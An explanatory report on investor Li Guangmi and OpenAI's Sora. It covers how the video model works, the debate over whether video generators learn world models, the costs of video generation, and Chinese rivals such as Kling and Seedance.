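# Li Guangmi on Sora, video generation and world models

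## Who Li Guangmi is and how Li read Sora in February 2024

Li Guangmi (李广密) is the founder and chief executive of Shixiang (拾象), an investment firm in Beijing. On 15 February 2024, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, unveiled Sora, a model that could turn a written description into a video of up to a minute. OpenAI argued that a network trained on enough video begins to learn how the physical world behaves, and that a much larger one might become a general simulator of that world. The argument matters to people who fund AI companies because it bears on whether video generation is a business of its own or part of the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

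Li's view of Sora is harder to establish. A search found no text or recording of Li's February 2024 analysis, no later dated remark by Li on video or multimodal models, and no list of Shixiang's investments. Li's main conclusion, how Li ranked Sora against ChatGPT or GPT-4, and what financial stake Li had in the answer therefore remain unknown. The analysis most likely appeared in Shixiang's newsletter, Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽), or in an interview by Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺), a business journalist who covers Chinese technology. Zhang's podcast episodes are conversations lasting two to seven hours. Pod Engine's directory entry for the podcast, *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, lists 161 episodes up to October 2026, 101 of them with transcripts.

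Li has taken part in public discussions of AI, including one at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu hosted in Beijing on 10 January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation* (2026). Li moderated a panel there. In the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, the panel was discussing whether one company should build both the underlying model and the product on top of it. The argument was that consumer services such as ChatGPT and its Chinese counterpart Doubao still combined the two, while business software was splitting into layers. Li asked Yao Shunyu, who had recently joined Tencent, how this would develop in China. This is a typical investor's question and doesn't indicate what Li thinks about video.

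By contrast, OpenAI's own claims about Sora are public and detailed, and an investor judging the model that month had to rely on them. The claims depend on a few terms that people use loosely.

AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions differ. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* describes one common definition, which requires average human performance across a wide range of abilities. This definition is based only on behaviour, as the Turing test is, and it lets developers work backwards from a list of tasks to a plan. By that standard, a video model counts as progress towards AGI only if what it learns from video also helps with other tasks, however beautiful its footage is.

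A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data; China Daily's *Multimodal LLMs pursuing AGI now* (2024) lists text, images, audio and video. Sora is multimodal because it accepts text, images and video and produces images and video.

Writers use the term "world model" in two senses. In the strict sense, a world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. It estimates p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and an action a. *World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes an early example, a network that predicted the next compressed frame of a video game from the frames so far and the player's move. Other writers apply the term to any generator of realistic video. A text-to-video model instead estimates p(video | text), the probability of a whole clip given a description. It may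 capture a good deal about how scenes unfold, but a user can't intervene halfway through a clip, for example by pushing a glass off a table, and see what the model predicts will happen next.

### How Sora works

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), a technical report released with the launch, outlines the method but leaves out implementation details. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* explains that Sora is a latent diffusion model, a known type of network that learns to turn noise into images or video inside a compressed representation.

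Compression comes first because raw video contains so much data. A four-second clip at 256 by 256 pixels and 24 frames a second contains almost 19 million numbers, one for each of the three colour values of every pixel in every frame. A compression network shrinks the clip in both space and time to a much smaller block of numbers, the latent representation. Sora learns from and generates only these blocks rather than pixels.

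Sora then cuts the block into spacetime patches, each covering a small area over a few frames. Patches serve the same purpose in Sora as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, do in a language model. OpenAI has not published the sizes, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. If the network shrinks each side of the frame by a factor of eight and the time axis by a factor of four, the four-second clip becomes a grid of 32 by 32 by 24. Patches of 2 by 2 by 1 divide that grid into 6,144 pieces. At the same ratios, a minute of video at 1920 by 1080 has nearly three million. If the network compares every patch with every other, as a standard transformer does, the long clip needs more than 200,000 times as many comparisons as the short one, which is enough on its own to make minute-long video a hard engineering problem.

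Then comes training, which works by spoiling clean patches and having the network repair them. OpenAI left out its exact formulas, but the standard version runs as follows. Call the clean patches of a training video z₀. The procedure picks a noise level t and mixes in random noise ε:

zₜ = αₜz₀ + σₜε

At low noise levels, αₜ is close to 1 and σₜ is close to 0, so the video is almost intact. At the highest level, almost only noise remains. The network f takes the noisy patches, the noise level and the text caption c, and predicts the clean patches. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average squared error ‖f(zₜ, t, c) − z₀‖² over many videos and all noise levels.

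Generation takes many steps because of that objective. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of all the clean videos that could have produced the noisy input. When the input is nearly pure noise, there are a vast number of such videos, and their mean is a blur. Sora therefore starts from a grid of random patches, predicts the clean video, moves only part of the way towards that prediction, and predicts again from the slightly cleaner result. Each step rules out more possible videos and sharpens the picture, and the text prompt guides every step. A separate network, the decoder, then turns the finished patches into pixels.

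The shape of the starting grid fixes the length and format of the clip. According to OpenAI, Sora cleans up the whole grid together, so the end of a clip can shape its beginning as much as the beginning shapes the end. This differs from how a physics engine simulates events, computing each moment from the one before. OpenAI demonstrated this by extending one segment of video backwards in time to produce three clips that open differently but reach the same ending.

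The network that does the repairing is a diffusion transformer. Earlier diffusion models mostly used a U-Net, an image-processing network that shrinks a picture in stages and then enlarges it again. ChinAI's *Can Chinese companies keep up with Sora?* explains that replacing the U-Net with a transformer brings the scalability of large language models to visual tasks, meaning that more training compute fairly reliably improves the results. OpenAI illustrated this by generating clips from the same prompts and starting noise at successive stages of training. The quality improved markedly as compute increased, but OpenAI published only samples and no measurements, so the comparison doesn't show how large the effect is.

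Much of Sora's ability to follow prompts came from the captions in its training data. Internet videos seldom come with full descriptions, so OpenAI trained a captioning model and used it to write detailed descriptions of every video in the training set. When a user typed a short prompt, a GPT model expanded it into a similarly detailed one before passing it to Sora. In Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Sora* (2024), Professor Zou Junni gave an outside estimate of the design and counted this captioning system as one of three main modules, along with the encoder-decoder and the diffusion transformer.

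OpenAI also kept training videos at their original size and shape instead of following the usual practice of cropping or trimming them to one standard. For comparison, it trained a second version on square crops, which sometimes left the subject half out of the frame. Sora framed its subjects better and could produce anything from widescreen to upright phone format. OpenAI treated a still image as a video one frame long.

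### What OpenAI showed on 15 February 2024

The launch page showed sample clips with their prompts. In one, a woman in a black leather jacket walks down a wet Tokyo street that reflects the neon lights. In another, woolly mammoths cross a snowy meadow. OpenAI wrote on the page that it wanted to teach AI to understand and simulate the physical world in motion, so that models could help people with problems that require interaction with the real world. The clips came out just after Lunar New Year, and many Chinese researchers worried that the gap with foreign AI was widening again.

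The technical report also described Sora's editing abilities. Sora could animate a still picture, join two unrelated clips with a smooth transition, and make a video loop seamlessly. It could also restyle existing footage using SDEdit, which adds noise to the footage and then has the model remove the noise under a new prompt, changing the look while keeping the layout.

Four other behaviours were the main evidence for the "world simulator" claim. When the camera moved, people and scenery shifted consistently, as they would in three-dimensional space. Objects and characters often persisted after something blocked them from view or after they left the frame. Actions sometimes had lasting effects, such as a painter's strokes staying on the canvas or a man leaving bite marks in a burger. When a prompt mentioned the video game Minecraft, Sora both rendered the game's world and controlled the player.

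OpenAI stressed that nobody had built these behaviours in. The network had no special machinery for objects or three-dimensional space, and OpenAI called the results "purely phenomena of scale". It reasoned that since some ability to simulate had appeared through scaling (adding compute, data and parameters), further scaling was "a promising path" towards capable simulators of the physical and digital world and of the people and animals in it. OpenAI presented such a simulator as a goal and did not say that Sora had reached it.

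The report acknowledged that Sora did not accurately model many basic interactions, such as glass shattering, and that food did not always change when someone ate it. Long clips also lost coherence, and objects appeared from nowhere.

This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. OpenAI chose the clips and gave no success rates. It said only that objects persist "often, though not always" and that actions "sometimes" have lasting effects, so an outsider could not tell whether the bite marks appeared in most attempts or in one out of fifty. Object persistence emerged with more compute, which makes it more likely that other regularities will follow, but persistence may be much easier to learn from footage than the way glass breaks. Testing whether a model has learned a rule or copied examples also requires more control than a set of selected clips allows. The Minecraft clip comes closest to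 a world model in the strict sense because it shows both actions and their results. But Sora generated the player's moves itself, and OpenAI did not show that a person could supply different moves and get the right consequences.

The link from simulator to AGI also came from OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is the "GPT-1 of video" with plans to scale* reports that the company saw simulating the real world as a crucial step towards AGI, and that Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, two of Sora's developers, called the model "the GPT-1 of video" in a talk at AGI House. GPT-1, OpenAI's first transformer language model, was basic research from 2018 that few people outside the field used. ChatGPT followed more than four years later, on a model from the GPT-3.5 series. The comparison is therefore modest about the Sora of 2024 but very ambitious about its successors, because it assumes that video models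 will improve as much as language models did.

OpenAI kept that ranking in *Sora 2 is here*, its announcement of the second version on 30 September 2025, which again called the original "in many ways the GPT‑1 moment for video". In the Chinese edition, *Sora 2 发布* (2025), OpenAI describes the new model as video's GPT-3.5 moment and says systems of this kind are essential for training AI that deeply understands the physical world. It also acknowledges that large-scale training on video was still in its infancy compared with language. By OpenAI's comparison, video went from its GPT-1 stage to its GPT-3.5 stage in under twenty months, while text took more than four years. The company closed the Sora product on 26 April 2026, less than seven months after announcing Sora 2.

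## Whether learning to generate video teaches a model how the world works

OpenAI's case for video as a route to AGI rests on four claims. First, a model has to keep track of objects and forces to predict video well. Second, larger models will track them better, because scaling improves prediction. Third, what the models learn will also apply to situations missing from their training footage, including the results of actions nobody filmed. Fourth, this knowledge will make AI more capable in general than training on text alone could.

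It is unclear without a record of Li's analysis which of these claims Li accepted, or whether Li later came to think that language and coding matter more than vision. But the claims can still be tested, and most of the dispute is about the one concerning unfamiliar situations.

### Why predicting video might require physics

Suppose a ball rolls behind a sofa and comes out the other side. While the sofa hides it, the frames don't show the ball, so a model predicts the later frames much better if it keeps an estimate of the ball's position and speed. If the ball was at x₁ in one frame and x₂ in the next, then k frames later it should be near x₂ + k(x₂ − x₁). Nobody has to program this formula, because training penalizes wrong predictions, and a network that computes something equivalent gets a smaller penalty.

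Sora's development fits this account, since object permanence emerged as OpenAI added compute. Earlier video models tended to show impossible events to satisfy a prompt. When a basketball player missed a shot, for example, the ball might jump into the hoop anyway. In Sora 2, according to OpenAI, a missed ball bounces off the backboard. This is better evidence of learning how the world works than sharper images would be, because the easy way to satisfy the prompt is to show the shot going in. OpenAI gave no figure for how often the ball still moves unrealistically.

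Three members of the Sora 2 team also argued, in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, that a bit of video carries less intelligence than a bit of text but that there is far more video. If each bit of video carried a thousandth as much intelligence as a bit of text, and there were ten thousand times as many bits, video would carry ten times as much in total. A developer would have to process all those extra bits to get it, so the argument works only if compute is cheap enough.

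*Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, draws on cognitive science to argue that video generation is a natural foundation for a world model, because vision is the main sense through which people and robots learn about their surroundings. But people and robots also move around and handle things, which a video generator does not do.

The argument about the ball also has a gap, because a network can lower its error either by finding the rule or by storing many similar clips. As long as the test resembles the training footage, both strategies give nearly the same predictions.

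### LeCun's objection

Within a week of Sora's launch, Lazzaro (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s Sora has left AI experts either enthused or skeptical* that the field was divided. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the most prominent sceptic. He argued that generating realistic video is very different from causal prediction. A vast number of clips would satisfy the prompt "a glass falls off a table", and a generator needs to produce only one of them. An agent deciding whether to push a particular glass in a particular way needs to know what could happen to that glass, and there are far fewer possible outcomes.

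In a 2022 paper, LeCun argued for world models as the basis for machines that reason, plan and act. According to 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, he doubts that a system deserves to be called an agent if it cannot predict the consequences of its own actions.

Correlations in the footage make the problem worse. Suppose it rains in 20% of a model's training clips, and people have umbrellas open in 90% of the rainy clips and 5% of the dry ones. Given a frame with an open umbrella and no view of the sky, the model should put the probability of rain at 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. That is correct for the footage, but if an agent opens an umbrella, the chance of rain stays at 20%. A model that learns only what tends to appear together will still give 82%, which is the wrong figure for planning.

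Text prompts also make it harder to tell what a model has learned. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a generated apple falls, it is unclear whether the model has captured the dynamics of the scene or simply followed a prompt that mentioned falling. A fairer test would show the apple leaving a hand, with a prompt that doesn't say what happens next.

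There are good replies to LeCun. A lot of footage shows people acting on things, so a model trained on video of a hand pushing a glass can learn what pushes do. Developers can also start the model from real frames, which rules out most of the clips that would fit a description alone, and they can train it to take actions as input. Google's Genie 3 generates frames in real time as the user moves through a scene, which brings it closer to estimating p(s′ | s, a). 钛媒体's *通往AGI之路，字节要同时修两条* reported in September 2026 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was preparing a real-time model based on its video generator Seedance. It was to run at 20 frames a second with a delay of about 0.05 seconds, or one frame.

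These replies weaken the claim that video generation is a dead end, but even according to them, watching video is not enough for a model to learn how the world works. A model's response to a user's input can also be fast and still be wrong.

LeCun's alternative is to stop predicting pixels. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder E turns the present scene x and the future scene y into compact descriptions, and a predictor P tries to get from one to the other. In simplified form, with an action a, training minimizes

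‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

JEPA's encoder can drop unpredictable details, such as the exact flutter of every leaf. Sora also works on compressed video, but its compressed form has to keep enough detail for the decoder to rebuild the picture. An encoder that gave every scene the same description would reduce JEPA's prediction error to zero without learning anything, so the training method needs a safeguard against that.

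### The ByteDance experiment

The best-known attempt to test whether video models learn rules or copy examples is *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, which Bingyi Kang and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in November 2024. They trained diffusion transformers, the same general type of network as Sora, on simulated two-dimensional videos. Because the videos were simulated, they knew the exact physical law behind every clip and could measure the error in a ball's speed without relying on how the clip looked.

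The basic clips showed one ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding head-on, or one ball following the curved path of a throw. The collisions were perfectly elastic, meaning that no energy was lost, so a single formula gives the first ball's velocity afterwards:

v₁′ = [(m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂] / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, which depended on the size of the balls, and v₁ and v₂ are the velocities before impact. The model received the first three frames and generated the rest. The models in these basic tests ranged from about 22 million to about 310 million parameters, and the training sets ranged from 30,000 to 3 million clips.

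The researchers tested predictions within known patterns, predictions outside them, and new combinations of familiar elements, according to The Decoder's *AI video generators like OpenAI's Sora don't grasp basic physics, study finds*. The models did very well within the range of sizes and speeds seen in training, and larger models with more data did better still. When the balls were bigger, smaller, faster or slower than any in training, the errors were about ten times as large, and neither more data nor a larger model reduced them much.

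The combination test used busier scenes in which several kinds of object fell and hit one another. The researchers built these from templates and kept some templates out of training. With 6 templates in the training set, human raters found 67% of the generated videos physically abnormal. With 60 templates, the figure fell to 10%.

In one of the study's tests, the researchers trained a model on balls moving at speeds between 2.5 and 4 units per time step, then gave it three frames of a ball slower than any in its training data. A ball moving at a constant 1.5 units per time step, for example, would be at 0, 1.5 and 3 in those frames and should be at 4.5 in the next. Instead, the model sped the ball up towards the training range. A second model was trained on the same clips plus their mirror images, so its data included balls moving in both directions. It sometimes made a slow ball reverse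 direction, probably because a ball moving the other way was the closest match in its training data.

Kang and colleagues called this "case-based" generalization, in which the model imitates the nearest training example. They found that colour mattered most in determining which example was nearest, followed by size, speed and shape. A model trained only on blue balls and red squares turned a red ball into a red square.

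The result is strong evidence that a model can generate accurate-looking motion without having found the law behind it, contrary to what people inferred from Sora. It is weaker evidence about today's commercial systems. The networks in the study were tiny by comparison and were trained only on simulated shapes, so little in their training favored a general law of motion over a rule that worked between 2.5 and 4. The combination test is also more encouraging than the study's reputation suggests. Most everyday scenes are new arrangements of familiar things, and the models got steadily better at predicting such arrangements as the training data became more varied. But an engineer or a robot also needs correct predictions in rare cases that nobody filmed.

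### Tests since 2025

In January 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues applied LeCun's distinction to real footage with the Physics-IQ benchmark, described in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 physical set-ups, gave video models the opening of each, and compared the continuations with what really happened. They filmed everything twice, and a score of 100 meant that a model's video came as close to the real event as the second take did. The best model scored about 30. Sora scored about 10, even though its clips were the hardest to tell from real ones. The comparison is a little unfair to Sora, which was given a single still image while the top model was given several frames. But across all the models, realism was a poor guide to physical accuracy.

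*WorldModelBench* (2025) instead checks for visible violations of physics. It gives a clip one point for each of five laws the clip follows: objects don't move without a force, deform strangely, pass through each other or float, and liquids flow naturally. This catches glaring errors, but a clip can get all five points and still be wrong. A ball dropped from one metre should land after about 0.45 seconds. If it lands after 0.6 seconds in the clip, few viewers would notice, but a robot relying on that timing to catch a real ball would miss.

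The evidence on the other side comes mostly from Veo 3, a video model Google released in May 2025. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Veo 3 can generate a clip of a basketball bouncing downstairs in which the motion is consistent with gravity and momentum and the ball deforms on impact. However, bouncing balls are common in online video, so this success may be within the range of the model's training data.

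*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), by Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is harder to explain that way. They gave Veo 3 an image and an instruction and treated the resulting video as its answer. Without special training for these tasks, it could pick out objects, find edges, simulate the use of tools, and solve mazes by moving a marker from start to finish without crossing a wall. On five-by-five mazes, it found a valid path within ten attempts 78% of the time, against 14% for Veo 2, which was about five months older. Ten attempts is generous, and a maze involves no forces. But the improvement between versions is what one would expect if the scaling argument is right, and the tasks are very different from making attractive footage.

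By June 2026, the survey *World Models* (2026) had concluded that current generators capture regularities, such as that objects usually fall and liquids flow, without enforcing physical laws as hard constraints. This doesn't settle whether they learn how the world works, since a network could follow a law very closely with nothing inside it that enforces the law. The size of a model's errors in unfamiliar cases matters more, but it is hard to measure for leading models such as Veo 3 and Sora 2, because outsiders don't know what footage they were trained on and so can't tell which cases are unfamiliar. The survey leaves open whether a model can ever learn enough from passive video or has to interact with the world.

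### What counts as a world model in 2026

Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute whose remarks 蒋 reports, says the term has become a label for whatever current AI lacks. Several groups have tried to define it, and each has a product or research programme that does well under its own definition.

World Labs, the company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, starts from the standard reinforcement learning loop. An agent takes an action, which changes the state of the world, and then receives an observation that reveals part of the new state. In its essay, which 钛媒体's *李飞飞万字长文刷屏* reprints in full, World Labs classifies models by which part of this loop they output. A renderer outputs observations, meaning pixels for people to look at. A simulator outputs the state itself, with geometry and physics that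 a program can use in calculations. A planner outputs actions.

Text-to-video models are renderers under this scheme, and so is Genie 3, despite being interactive. The essay describes a drone shot over a city that looks flawless from above, but the buildings fall apart if the viewer tries to drive through the streets. World Labs considers simulators the most important of the three because both pictures and the consequences of actions follow from the state. Its product, Marble, generates 3D scenes with collision meshes, the surfaces a physics engine uses to detect contact between objects.

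Wang Zhongyuan, who heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, sets a stricter test. At a press briefing reported in *对话智源王仲远* (董, 2026), Wang said that a real world model predicts the "next physical state" and that video generation is not a world model. By Wang's standard, a world model has to get the physics right, trace results back to actions, stay consistent over long periods and cope with new situations. In one of Wang's examples, a bottle fills with water next to a clock. When the camera turns away and comes back, the clock should have moved on by exactly the time that passed.

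Wang also noted that a video model will generate flying pigs. People can imagine flying pigs too, so this doesn't by itself show that the model misunderstands the world. The danger is that a robot could rely on a model that doesn't distinguish the possible scenes it generates from the impossible ones.

Wang and World Labs agree on most of the facts about Sora but disagree on whether to call it a world model. Their disagreement about Marble is more substantial, because Wang holds that reconstructing a space in 3D doesn't capture its physical state. Wang rejects JEPA for a similar reason, arguing that it predicts compressed images rather than physics. Wang says the academy's own attempt, Physis-v0.1, is at a very early stage.

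Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University places video generation at the lowest of five levels of world models. 机器之心's *世界模型到底是什么？* (2026) explains the levels using the example of a glass near the edge of a table. At level 1, a model generates a convincing clip of the glass falling and breaking. At level 2, the scene keeps responding when the user changes the direction of the push. At level 3, the model judges whether there is time to catch the glass and outputs movements a robot can carry out. At level 4, the system notices the danger without instructions and learns from its failures. At level 5, several agents divide up the work. Zhu's team places existing systems in the first three levels.

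Unlike the other definitions, the ladder includes the claim that a model can start by generating video and progress to acting. Motus2, a robot model from Zhu's team, gives this some support. Its training used about 130,000 hours of first-person recordings of people and just over 100 hours of robot data, so nearly all of what it learned came from watching. But these recordings show hands at work from the point of view of the person using them, which ordinary internet video rarely does. The tests so far also cover only particular robots and tasks.

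Sora meets World Labs' definition of a renderer and Zhu's level 1, which supports Li's claim if Li meant only that Sora produces convincing views of a world. The claim is too strong if Li meant that Sora predicts what an action will change, because Sora fails Wang's test and is neither a simulator nor at level 2. The claim that video training is a useful first step towards a model that can make such predictions fits Zhu's levels best, and Motus2 and the work on Veo 3 make it more plausible than it was in February 2024.

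### The argument for coding instead

Even a good model of the physical world might not be the quickest way to AGI. In *The Demise of Sora*, weijinresearch argues that coding is a better route because code gives clear feedback, such as whether a program compiles or a test passes. A coding agent can act, observe the result and correct itself thousands of times without doing any physical damage. On this view, LeCun's criticism of language models applies to systems that only predict text, not to agents that work in a loop with tools and so have a kind of body in the world of symbols.

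The point about feedback is strong. It explains why progress in coding can be so fast, and coding skill carries over to any task that software can do. The same essay is less convincing when it treats the closure of Sora as proof that adding video doesn't lead to general intelligence. A product can lose money while the model behind it learns a great deal, and the essay reports that the Sora team moved on to robotics. An agent also can't learn from passing a software test how a shirt will crumple when it folds one.

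Language models can also give good answers without a coherent picture of the world. 蒋 describes a 2024 study that trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi journeys. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to take a detour, which suggests that it had no reliable map of the streets. ByteDance found something similar with the balls, where predictions were good in familiar situations but poor in unfamiliar ones. A coding agent has an advantage because it can run its program and detect its mistakes.

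Vision can be part of that check. KrASIA's *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 expose widening divide over native multimodality* describes how agents that build websites and operate software increasingly use images to inspect their own work. An agent that reads only a web page's code can miss that a button covers the text, which would be obvious in an image of the finished page. This requires a model that can interpret images, but not one that can generate video.

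## Compute, data and the chances of Chinese competitors

A search found no statement by Li about the compute or data that video models need, and no estimate by Li of how far behind Chinese companies were. It did find one passing remark about Sora, made when Li opened the AGI-Next panel in January 2026. Li said Silicon Valley companies had stopped trying to do everything and begun to specialize. One example, in Geopolitechs' translation, was that "Sora is all in on video", while others concentrated on coding or agents. The example is a little odd, because Sora was one product of a company that also made ChatGPT. Li didn't say whether specializing in video was a good strategy.

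Li may have had money at stake in the question. F4 Fund's *Shixiang Capital*, an entry in an investor database, lists ByteDance and the language-model developer DeepSeek among Shixiang's holdings. ByteDance makes Seedance, one of the best-known Chinese video generators. The entry doesn't include video generation among the firm's four investment themes, which are AGI labs, robotics, AI for science, and software built around agents. It is a secondary source and doesn't give the size or date of the ByteDance holding, so it doesn't establish what Li stood to gain or lose from video in February 2024.

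There is far more evidence about the costs of video models and about the Chinese companies that built them.

### Why video is expensive

The cost of a clip depends mainly on how many spacetime patches it contains. For a clip of F frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, the number of patches is

N = F/(cₜpₜ) × H/(cₛpₛ) × W/(cₛpₛ)

Here cₜ and cₛ are the factors by which the model compresses time and space, and pₜ and pₛ are the length and width of a patch in the compressed video.

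OpenAI keeps Sora's values secret, but *Movie Gen* (2024) gives the equivalent ones for Meta's video model. That model makes 16-second clips of 256 frames, at 16 frames a second and 768 by 768 pixels. It compresses each clip by a factor of eight in time, height and width, then divides the result into patches that are two by two in space and one deep in time. Each clip therefore has 32 × 48 × 48 = 73,728 patches.

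In every layer of the network, each patch goes through some calculations on its own. The network also compares it with every other patch, an operation called attention. If d is the number of values that the network keeps for each patch, a layer needs roughly

24Nd² + 4N²d

arithmetic operations. The first term grows in proportion to the number of patches, and the second, for attention, grows with its square. Movie Gen keeps 6,144 values per patch, so attention already makes up about two-thirds of the work in a 16-second clip. Applying the same settings to a full minute gives these rough figures:

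| Clip | Patches | Attention cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds, 768 × 768, 16 frames a second | 73,728 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 seconds, 768 × 768, 16 frames a second | 276,480 | 14 | 11 |
| 60 seconds, 1920 × 1080, 24 frames a second | about 1.46 million | about 390 | about 270 |

The network also repeats this computation many times, because it removes the noise in steps. Suppose it takes 50 steps and runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, a common way to make a model follow prompts more closely. With Movie Gen's 48 layers, the 16-second clip then takes about 10¹⁸ operations, some 16,000 times as many as a language model of the same size (30 billion parameters) uses to write a thousand tokens.

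A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish the short clip in 40 minutes and cost about $1.30 if it rents for $2 an hour. The widescreen minute would take just over a week and cost about $360. In March 2024, an industry insider told the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* that a one-minute continuous shot might cost more to make with Sora than to film (Huang, Cui and Ren, 2024). On these assumptions, that would be true of a simple scene that one person could film on a phone, but it would be true of a professional shoot only if the user needed many attempts or Sora was much less efficient than the model assumed here.

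Developers avoid much of this computation by compressing the video harder, enlarging low-resolution footage afterwards, or making a long video in segments. A minute made in one piece takes as much compute as eleven of the 16-second clips in the table, while four separate 15-second segments take less than four of those clips. But if the network makes the segments separately, it never compares the patches in the first with those in the last, so a character's jacket may change colour.

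In Sequoia Capital's *The Rise of Generative Media*, the founders of fal, a company that runs video models for other businesses, say these models are compute-bound, unlike language models. This means that their speed is limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. A language model writes one token at a time and has to fetch its parameters from memory for each one, so the chip's arithmetic units are often idle. A video model keeps those units busy by processing all its patches together.

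This difference made American export controls a particular problem for Chinese video companies. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with the controls, had slightly faster memory than the standard H100 but only about 15% of its arithmetic speed. It was therefore much better suited to running language models than to generating video.

### Training costs and data

OpenAI showed Sora improving with training compute by comparing clips made at a base level of compute, four times that level and 32 times that level, but it didn't say how large the base level was. A competitor could learn from the clips that more compute would help, but not how much it would need.

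*Open-Sora 2.0* (2025), from the Singapore company HPC-AI Tech, suggests that training a video model need not be very expensive. The company trained a model with 11 billion parameters for about $200,000. It scored within one percentage point of Sora on VBench, a set of automated tests of video quality, though these tests don't capture everything viewers notice. The company saved money by doing most of the training at low resolution, where clips have fewer patches. It also started from Flux, an existing image model, so the $200,000 excludes the cost of training Flux.

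The two results are compatible. OpenAI's comparison shows that more compute improves a given method, while Open-Sora 2.0 shows that the cost of reaching a level someone else has already reached can fall quickly. This helps followers more than leaders, because a follower can skip the failed experiments, use published methods and start from open models. But it still has to pay the running costs, which grow with every user.

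The other major requirement is data. Meta trained Movie Gen on around 100 million videos. If each had been a full 16-second clip at the highest resolution, they would have come to about 7.4 trillion patches, roughly half the 15 trillion text tokens Meta used to train its language model Llama 3. Movie Gen learned to make videos from this data, but not to answer questions or write programs. This fits what Bill Peebles and colleagues conceded in the Sequoia Capital interview, that video holds less intelligence per bit.

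A competitor also needs a good captioning model and the compute to run it over all its footage, because Sora relied on detailed captions written by another model. Many people in China had expected the country's huge stores of data to give it an advantage in AI. Feng and Jiang write in *OpenAI's Sora pours 'cold water' on China's AI dreams* that Sora's launch made it clear that data quality was critical.

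### The Chinese position in early 2024

Investors were more excited than discouraged at first. Feng reports in *Chinese entrepreneurs express awe and fear of OpenAI's Sora text-to-video generator* that an index of 49 Chinese companies connected with video generation rose 11.9% on the Monday after the launch. Some business leaders thought China was less far behind in video than in other areas of AI, though they worried about American sanctions.

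Two start-ups, Aishi (also called AIsphere) and Shengshu, had just raised new money to develop models that could match Sora, according to Caixin's *OpenAI's Sora Dazzles* (2024). Aishi's founder, Wang Changhu, had been an executive at ByteDance. Aishi had raised about 100 million yuan in a round led by Fortune Capital, and its generator, PixVerse, attracted more than a million visits in February. In May, Caixin's *China's Dwindling AI Chip Stockpile Leaves Little Room for Sora Copycats* (2024) reported that Wang aimed to match Sora within six months by adding staff and resources. In the same article, Shengshu's chief executive, Tang Jiayu, acknowledged that video models posed substantial computational challenges compared with language models.

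Larger companies were more cautious. On an earnings call on 28 February, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, stressed an "application-driven" approach to video generation. Caixin's *Sora Takes Another Step Forward* (2024) described a considerable gap between Chinese models and Sora, and said that export controls and strict domestic regulation made the shortage of compute worse. But it also reported that the owners of short-video platforms had reason to invest because they constantly needed fresh content.

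That reason proved more important than the caution. The owner of a short-video platform already has engineers who handle video on a vast scale and millions of users who might want to make clips. It can also pay for chips out of its advertising revenue. A start-up with 100 million yuan (about $14 million) has none of these advantages.

### Kling and Seedance

Kuaishou, which runs one of China's largest short-video apps, released Kling, the first Chinese model to compete widely with Sora, on 6 June 2024. This was less than four months after OpenAI unveiled Sora. Kuaishou said Kling could make clips of up to two minutes at 1920 by 1080. People could apply to use it straight away, six months before OpenAI opened Sora to the public on 9 December 2024. Until then, the public could only watch OpenAI's samples.

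This shows that chip limits had not kept a Chinese company out of the market for even half a year. It doesn't prove that Kling was as good as the Sora of February 2024, because both companies chose their own launch clips, and a maximum length doesn't indicate how often a long clip stays coherent.

Kling also found paying customers. In its quarterly results, Kuaishou reported Kling revenue of more than 150 million yuan for the first quarter of 2025, 250 million for the second and 300 million for the third, for a nine-month total of over 700 million yuan, or roughly $100 million. This was still less than 1% of Kuaishou's total revenue, and the revenue figures don't show whether Kling made a profit after compute costs.

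ByteDance followed with Seedance, and released version 2.0 in February 2026. The newsletter *Seedance creates new movie-making interface* describes how the model accepts text, images, video and audio together. A user can refer to each uploaded file in the prompt with an @ sign, for example to take a character's face from a photograph and the camera movement from an existing clip. This control is more useful to a film-maker than a slightly sharper picture, because it replaces much of the trial and error of describing a shot in words. A failed attempt uses as much compute as a good one, so needing fewer attempts also makes a finished shot cheaper.

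By 2026, Chinese companies were competing with OpenAI in video on fairly equal terms. Established platforms, which had seemed hesitant two years earlier, did the most to close the gap. Even Baidu changed course and released a video generator, MuseSteamer, in July 2025.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on 25 March 2026 that it would stop offering Sora, and stopped a month later. The notice OpenAI has since added to the Sora 2 launch page gives no reason.

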